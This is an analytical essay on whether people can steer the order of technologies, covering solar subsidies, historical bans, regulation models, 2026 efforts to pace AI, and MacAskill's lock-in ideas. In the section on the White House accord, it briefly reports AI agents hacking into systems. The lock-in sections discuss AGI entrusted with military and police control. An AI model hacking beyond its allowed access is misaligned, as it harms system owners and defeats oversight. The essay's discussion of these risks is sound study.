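The fall in the price of solar panels is the best evidence that people can choose the order in which technologies arrive. In 1976 panels cost about $100 per watt of capacity, in 2019 dollars, and hardly anyone used them except on satellites and in remote places. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed people who installed panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than ten times the wholesale price of electricity. Chinese firms then built huge factories to supply the growing market. The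 price per watt fell from about $5 in 2000 to $2 in 2010 and less than 40 cents in 2019. Electricity from a typical new solar plant cost about 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4 cents in 2023.

Solar power would presumably have become cheap eventually without subsidies, but perhaps decades later. The price has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. At that rate, a tenfold fall in price takes about ten doublings, which is a thousandfold increase in capacity. Between 2000 and 2019, capacity doubled about every two years. If satellites, remote cabins and other unsubsidised customers had doubled capacity every five years, the same fall in price would have taken 50 years instead of about 20.

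The five-year figure is a guess. The delay would have been shorter if some of the savings came from progress elsewhere, such as in computer chips, a possibility that Liebowitz and Margolis warn against overlooking. Still, it is hard to see who would have bought a thousand times as many panels at the old prices.

Drago regards renewable energy as one of the clearest examples of differential development, and says that it now provides close to half of all electricity. That figure is nearer to its share of generating capacity. Renewables, including hydroelectric dams, produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024. The subsidies made a substitute for fossil fuels available decades early, but the world still burned a record amount of coal that year.

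Germany's solar subsidies worked without an international agreement. German customers paid about €100 billion, and panels became cheaper for everybody. A single government can speed up a technology for the whole world if it is willing to pay, but it can't keep a technology out of the world unless every other capable government cooperates.

### Bans that held and bans that didn't

Sandberg reviews many attempts to restrict technologies. The table gives some of his cases, with a few added details.

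| Technology | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Most countries condemned or banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep | No confirmed case |
| Blinding laser weapons | A UN protocol of 1995 prohibited them before any army had used them | Little interest, though armies have lasers that dazzle |
| Weather as a weapon | A 1977 convention prohibited it | No useful version exists |
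| Strong encryption | The United States restricted exports in the 1990s | Now in every phone |
| Margarine | Canada prohibited it from 1886 to 1949, largely because of dairy lobbying | Now an ordinary food |

Sandberg thinks bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in private, when the rewards are high, or when many parties are involved. Research on a technology is easier to restrain than its use, because scientists usually work in the open and depend on funding. He adds that none of the bans was completely effective.

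He lists margarine among the failures, but Canada's dairy farmers held it back for 63 years. Delaying a dangerous virus for that long would give everyone else plenty of time to develop a vaccine.

Human cloning is weak evidence that people can hold back a technology, because so few people wanted it. Barnett and colleagues add that a country which cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

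Nuclear power is a harder case, since it had customers. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978. Barnett and colleagues think giving up new reactors was easy because coal and gas could do the same job at a similar cost. Nielsen argues instead that opponents, though they never won a general ban, made some kinds of reactor so expensive to develop that nobody explored them properly. Restraint can therefore reduce a technology's commercial potential, so that potential doesn't settle in advance whether restraint can work. Opposition wasn't the only cause of the halt, since high construction costs and slower growth in demand also deterred buyers. It's doubtful that the halt made anyone safer, because much of the electricity came from coal instead, which has killed far more people through air pollution than nuclear power has through accidents.

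The encryption controls failed because software is easy to copy. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which people could legally export and scan. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

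Even this failure affected the form of the technology. To comply with the rules, American companies had put deliberately weak encryption into the software they sold abroad. Many web servers still accepted it in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

### Does restraint fail when the advantage is large?

Barnett and colleagues use cases like these to support a narrower claim than their opening one. They argue that people can give up a technology if a substitute works nearly as well, but that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts to limit them.

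Drago objects that nobody could refute this claim, because whether a technology's advantage counts as decisive depends on whether people developed it. He thinks Barnett and colleagues are inferring how useful each technology was from whether it arrived.

Nuclear weapons show how this could happen. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, although dozens more could probably build them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. A defender of the claim can reply that Germany and Japan had American protection as a substitute, and that South Africa no longer faced much of a threat. Both replies are plausible, but if we look for a substitute only after learning that a country has held back, we will nearly always find one.

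The claim can be tested if someone judges the advantage in advance. AI is a good test case because governments and investors already agree that it could bring enormous economic and military gains. If the leading countries limited its development and the limit held for twenty years, Barnett and colleagues would be wrong. Drago is right about how they handle the historical cases, but their prediction about AI could still be proved false.

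Differential development can also succeed even if they are right. They concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and say only that nobody can forgo it entirely. In the virus example, governments needed only a delay. Bostrom's principle conflicts only with their claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people do, and solar power is evidence against that claim.

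### Knowing what to speed up

Steering also requires knowing which technologies are protective. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that helpful and harmful inventions are so closely related that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs".

Nielsen's notes on differential development give several examples of this dual use. A defensive shield against nuclear missiles may make a country that trusts it readier to strike first. Techniques for cooling the planet might limit climate change, but Bostrom has warned against developing versions that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. A vaccine can help an attacker who has immunised only their own side. In AI, training with human feedback made language models better behaved and also much easier to sell.

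Hardly anyone worries that safer aircraft or fire-resistant building materials will backfire. But these are improvements to familiar technologies, while the principle is supposed to guide decisions about new ones, whose effects are much harder to predict.

Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies included vaccines and better diagnostics, which few people would dispute. He also thought there was a strong initial case for pursuing superintelligence and surveillance. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether such lists mostly reflect the danger people happen to be discussing, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. Nielsen suggests that funders regularly get independent assessments from people with different backgrounds.

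Waiting for better information also creates a problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it and change is expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. For example, the chemist Thomas Midgley helped develop chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safer refrigerants. They weren't flammable or toxic, so a regulator at the time would have had good reason to approve them. Scientists didn't warn that the gases could destroy the ozone layer until 1974.

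Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. So a harmful technology can sometimes be controlled even after it is in wide use. There were few manufacturers, they could make substitutes, and the damage built up slowly enough for a late response to work. Cars were harder to change, although people had known for decades that petrol engines polluted more than electric ones.

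Some actors will also break any agreement to hold back. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, which most of his profession thought unacceptable. One defector can defeat the purpose of a ban if a single use would be catastrophic, but a few defectors matter much less if the harm depends on how widely people use the technology, as with refrigerants.

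### Who pays for protection?

Protective technologies often earn their developers less than they are worth to the public. Suppose a company could spend $100 million to develop an air filter that makes pandemics less likely, a benefit worth $1 billion to the public. If customers would pay only $60 million for the filter, because most of the benefit goes to other people, the company won't develop it. A prize of $50 million would change its decision.

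This is why Nielsen thinks a list of good technologies isn't enough. He describes the problem as getting a free society to give strong priority to protective work, which means changing its institutions and what its markets reward. Making one company's AI safe wouldn't solve the problem, in his view, because other people could build systems that weren't. He wouldn't give safety absolute priority, because he thinks doing so would eventually harm a society. He also notes that treating more technology as the cure for technology gives more power to the people who build it, a political drawback that supporters tend to overlook.

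Drago is more optimistic about markets. He thinks harmful technologies create customers for remedies, as fast food does for weight-loss drugs, and expects people to pay for tools that keep them employable as AI automates jobs. This could work when the victims know about the harm, have money and can wait for the remedy. In a pandemic, at least the last condition fails because people can't wait for protection. Governments have sometimes filled such gaps. In 2009 several of them and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that supplied pneumonia vaccines to poor countries, so that the companies could count on a market before building factories.

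### Regulating early or late

Economists disagree about whether to restrict a technology before anyone has seen it do harm. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for adopting it gradually at first, then faster as evidence accumulates that it is safe. In their model, a new technology spreads through many industries, and people can learn whether it is dangerous only by waiting. If it is, some industries won't be able to give it up. Firms adopt it too quickly because they ignore part of the damage it might do. If that damage would grow with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would leave people stuck with something more harmful.

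Gans (2024) reaches a different conclusion in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete over two periods, and either might be harmful. Scientists can work on whichever they like, and users can switch freely. Even so, an early lead attracts researchers. Suppose A has advanced by one step and B hasn't, scientists are evenly divided between them, and each group has an even chance of success. By Gans's formulas, A's scientists expect to earn 2.2 times as much as B's, so some of B's scientists will move to A.

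A regulator who pushes scientists towards B in case A proves harmful may not reduce the risk, because B might be harmful too and people find out only by using it. Gans also points out that more research on A can act as insurance, because it adds benefits that may outweigh the harm. Suppose each step of research adds 10 to A's benefits and the harm, if there is any, is 15. A harmful A is then worth −5 after one step, so people should abandon it, but 5 after two steps, so they should keep it. An early ban would prevent the second step, so Gans prefers to let development continue and make companies pay for any harm they cause.

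Most of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes about harm. If A's harm also grew by 15 with each step, a second step would lower A's value from −5 to −10, so more research would make things worse. Free switching also matters, because it removes the problem that most worries Acemoglu and Lensman. Gans's approach suits products whose harm is limited, because liability does little to prevent catastrophes.

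### Attempts to pace AI

People have tried to steer AI both by speeding up protective research and by slowing development. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. That October the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely.

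*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that the world might need to slow down if AI began to automate AI research, that no company or country could risk doing so alone, and that the means to coordinate a slowdown did not yet exist. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

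On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They did so after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Huamani and Chan (2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*) point out that any of the companies could have slowed down at any time. The obstacles were competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and resistance from President Trump.

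The resulting agreement was about safety checks. On 29 September, Trump and technology executives signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The standards are voluntary, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI from hacking into systems, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had recently done. At the same event, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres.

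According to Gan, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. It has no penalties or terms about speed, so in Gan's model of an AI race, each company still has the same reason to hurry. Audits might still make companies put more effort into safety. If three racing companies each raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in his pessimistic scenario would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though they would race faster.

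In Gan's model, if only one of the three companies slowed to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others would slow only a little, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 per cent. A rule that held all three to that pace would reduce it to 6 per cent, and a rule that delayed them by no more than a year would reduce it to 47 per cent. Gan also finds that the companies would slow down without a rule if each published its discoveries at once, since none could then get ahead. The model leaves out foreign competitors, who could also read those discoveries.

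There is little sign so far that the September statements slowed anyone down. Anthropic and OpenAI both released more capable models in November, though they may have begun training them before September. OpenAI did say that it would not sell shares to the public this year while it worked on safety, which is a bigger sacrifice than signing a voluntary accord.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but haven't agreed to slow its development. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 20 November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions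 that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement restricts how armies use AI but not how quickly anyone develops it, and AsiaOne describes the two countries as still competing for supremacy.

By Sandberg's conditions, a limit on training the largest models is more practical than the encryption controls were. Training needs huge data centres, and the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nielsen reports that in 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict its sales to China. People in the industry told him that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to replicate, and he guesses that catching up might take well over a decade. But the rewards for breaking a limit would be enormous. Finished models are also as easy to copy as PGP was, so a limit would have to take effect before somebody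 trained a dangerous model and released its weights.

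## How long can the effects of who came first last?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. Coming first let it use two of them on Japan, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Most advantages of coming first end because rivals catch up, the people in charge die or a new technology makes the old one irrelevant. The wash-out objection generalises this, holding that over a long enough period the effects of almost anything we do now will fade or become impossible to predict.

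In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel rejects the view that our choices should depend mainly on their effects on the far future. He argues that we can't be justified in expecting anything we do now to have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now. If the chain of events linking an action to its intended result has a 50 per cent chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in a number with three million digits. Even if the chance of breaking is only 1 per cent every million years, the chain has only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting that long.

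An effect can matter without lasting nearly that long. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a model in which events that cancel an early difference happen at a steady rate, r:

chance that the difference still matters after t years = e^(−rt).

At 1 per cent a year, that chance falls to one half after 69 years. At 0.01 per cent, it takes about 6,900 years.

Suppose a careful company builds a technology first and sets high safety standards. Its influence ends if the industry later abandons those standards, or once a less careful company would have adopted them anyway. Counterfactual delay, the extra time it would have taken for the same thing to happen without the innovator, therefore limits how long the innovator's influence can last.

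Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. On cautious assumptions, preventing extinction does more good if people eventually settle other stars and events that would cancel the benefit happen less than once in 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, such events must happen less than once in 83 million years. But with more generous guesses about what $1 million can achieve and how much good life Earth will support, once in 170 years is rare enough. How rare the events must be depends so heavily on these guesses that the model can't settle the comparison.

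There is some historical evidence of effects that last for centuries. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites research that traces differences in people's values to events whose institutional causes vanished long ago. It argues that values and institutions preserve each other, so either can outlast what produced it.

### MacAskill's reply

The philosopher William MacAskill answers the wash-out objection in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. He says an effect escapes the objection only if it could easily not have occurred, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we should expect the distant future to be.

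Many people who make the objection make an exception for human extinction, which seems obviously permanent. MacAskill replies that if humans died out, another species on Earth would probably build a civilisation eventually, and that if none did, aliens would have about an even chance of settling our part of the universe. On those figures, the chance that our part of the universe would stay empty is only about one in four. Preventing extinction therefore mostly changes who lives here, and it is worth less if the replacements would do just as well. Anyone willing to say that humans would do better than the replacements has little reason to refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

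MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

This definition also fits Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which a technology is certain to win once it is three users ahead, though nearly all its users have yet to arrive. But lock-in to a product needs no enforcement and lasts only as long as people want that kind of product. MacAskill is mostly concerned with powerful people who could change society but don't want to. A feature of society can be locked in before it exists. If one country became dominant after building superintelligence, that might largely settle how people would govern other planets long before anyone lived on them.

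### What could make power last

Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558, and the next year her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. MacAskill cites both queens as rulers who tried to suppress rival beliefs, but their reigns also show that such efforts often fail because rulers die and can't decide what their successors will believe.

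He thinks advanced AI could remove both limits. If Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated him, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also let human rulers live indefinitely. Rulers who preferred to die could still choose their successors' values, since most new minds would probably be AIs, which their makers could design to support the regime. People might even edit their own minds. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt.

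A society's values could become locked in without a dictator if one generation designed its successors. If moral progress depends on young people growing up to disagree with their parents, a well-meaning generation could end it, even without intending to, by building its own morality into everyone who came afterwards. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled societies in which people use AI frequently. They warn that values may lock in if developers don't update the AI as people's norms change.

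The mechanism that MacAskill describes in most detail is an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI). A government would first train an AGI to understand a constitution and to pursue the goal of enforcing it. It would then give the AGI control over the robots and AIs that did military and police work, and store copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. From time to time, the government would reload the original to check that later versions hadn't changed their goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

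Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AIs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that a country might make promises it could never take back, such as a commitment to retaliate against an attack even if doing so would greatly harm the country itself.

AI companies can already easily copy a model exactly or restore an old version. But they can't yet give a model a complicated goal and be sure that it will pursue that goal in unfamiliar situations, and the rest of the scheme is useless without that first step.

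A regime also has to survive threats from outside, though a world government would have no foreign enemies. Several powers could coexist indefinitely if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, which MacAskill thinks is plausible between star systems. Then whoever claimed a star system first might keep it, so the rules for dividing up space would have extremely long-lasting effects. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

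### If everything gets invented in the end

New technology has often overthrown an old order, but it could not do so once people had invented everything they could. They might reach that point if Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is right. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that possible technologies could provide. If they neglect one route to a capability, they will find another, or general progress will eventually make the neglected route easy enough to take only a tiny effort.

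The conjecture is weaker than the claim by Mechanize's founders that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people do, because it only concerns what people will eventually be able to do, not when they will do it or with which machines. Bostrom says it could be false if a technology is physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if people keep doing research and still never develop it. MacAskill's mechanisms could make it false in the second way, because an AGI that enforced a constitution forever could also enforce a permanent ban on a technology.

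If the conjecture is true, coming first matters because of what happens before others catch up. Suppose a cautious country would get a new weapon in 2040 and a reckless one in 2045, and both would have it by 2060 whichever came first. The order still matters if the reckless country would use the weapon while it had no rival. It also matters if either country would use a five-year lead to stop the other from ever getting the weapon, and only in that case would the lead be permanent.

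### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could stay in power for ever without knowing at the start how to do so. MacAskill imagines world leaders who can secure their position for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether leaders can keep power indefinitely depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, and the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. They have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but they will lose power eventually. If the risk also halves each period, they have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. Lengthening the periods is therefore not enough, because the risk in each period also has to fall.

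MacAskill suggests that the process might already have begun. The framers of the American constitution wrote down liberal values that have survived, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States builds superintelligence first and uses it to enforce institutions based on those values, the framers will have influenced the very distant future. The modifications matter, though, because the original constitution protected slavery, and an AGI that had faithfully enforced it from the start might have prevented abolition.

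MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. If the future were equally likely to be good or bad, a fall of that size would be like learning something that moved the probability of a good future from 50% to either 79% or 21%. That would be an extraordinary amount for one century to settle, but much would remain undecided.

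His estimate depends on advanced AI arriving soon. When he wrote, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years. His estimate also depends on somebody wanting to entrench their power. Many people in history have wanted to, but the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union by force.

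### Rivals

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky thinks technology could remove death, generational change and natural disasters as threats to a regime, but he is less sure it could remove competition between societies. He gives several reasons why competition might still end. For example, the major powers might agree to divide up space, or the first country to automate research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months.

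The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. If AI's capability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead is about 19 per cent more capable than its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. The leading AI companies are now within a few months of one another, so one of them could gain a permanent advantage only if progress became much faster and its rivals failed to copy or steal its work.

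Competition can also produce a lasting result that has little to do with who came first. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, though nobody had chosen this for humanity. The change has lasted, but it fails MacAskill's first condition because several peoples took up farming independently and any of them could have started the process.

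Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between states or a large defensive advantage could stop competition from deciding the future. If we give the first a 30 per cent chance, and each of the others the same chance if those before it don't happen, the chance that none of them happens is about 34 per cent.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition could itself cause lock-in. He adds that even a permanent ruler of Earth might meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

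### Drifting values

Hanson doubts that living forever would keep anyone's values stable. Cities, firms and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software never dies either, but it stops working properly as people modify it and as the systems around it change.

Karnofsky's answer is digital error correction: keeping several copies of anything important and restoring any copy that changes from the others. If three copies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least two are is only about 0.03 per cent. More copies and frequent checks can reduce the risk much further.

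This deals well with accidental damage but less well with new situations. An AGI could preserve every word of a rule against harming people and still have to decide whether the rule covered a kind of mind its writers hadn't imagined. Asking the original AGI would give a consistent answer, though perhaps not the one its makers would have wanted. A regime that refused to adapt might also fail at a problem its founders hadn't foreseen.

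### Better or worse?

MacAskill's third condition, that we can predict whether an effect will be good or bad, is the hardest to meet. Schwitzgebel shows how easy it is to invent a story with numbers to support either answer. If humanity has a 2 per cent chance of destroying itself each century, its chance of surviving 10,000 years is 13.3 per cent. But if a nuclear war had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and would frighten any survivors into cutting the risk to 1.9 per cent a century, the chance of survival would rise to 14 per cent, so the war appears beneficial. Schwitzgebel doesn't believe this, and he argues that we have no good way to tell which of these stories are right.

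The record of forecasting isn't encouraging. Tarsney cites studies in which political and economic experts often did little better than chance, and others in which accuracy fell as people looked further ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many past forecasts covering ten years or more were too vague to score.

However, predictions don't always get harder with distance. Bostrom points out that we may have no idea where a traveller will be after one hour and still know where she will be after five, because we know her destination. Some long-term predictions about power may be similar. MacAskill argues that people who manage to become dictators are unusually likely to be cruel, and that a dictator can avoid ever hearing a good argument against their views. So it is reasonable to expect a permanent dictatorship to be worse than a world in which power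 can change hands, even without knowing who the dictator would be. It is much harder to predict which of two companies or governments would make better use of a permanent lead, because their present intentions may be a poor guide to what they would do after decades without a rival.
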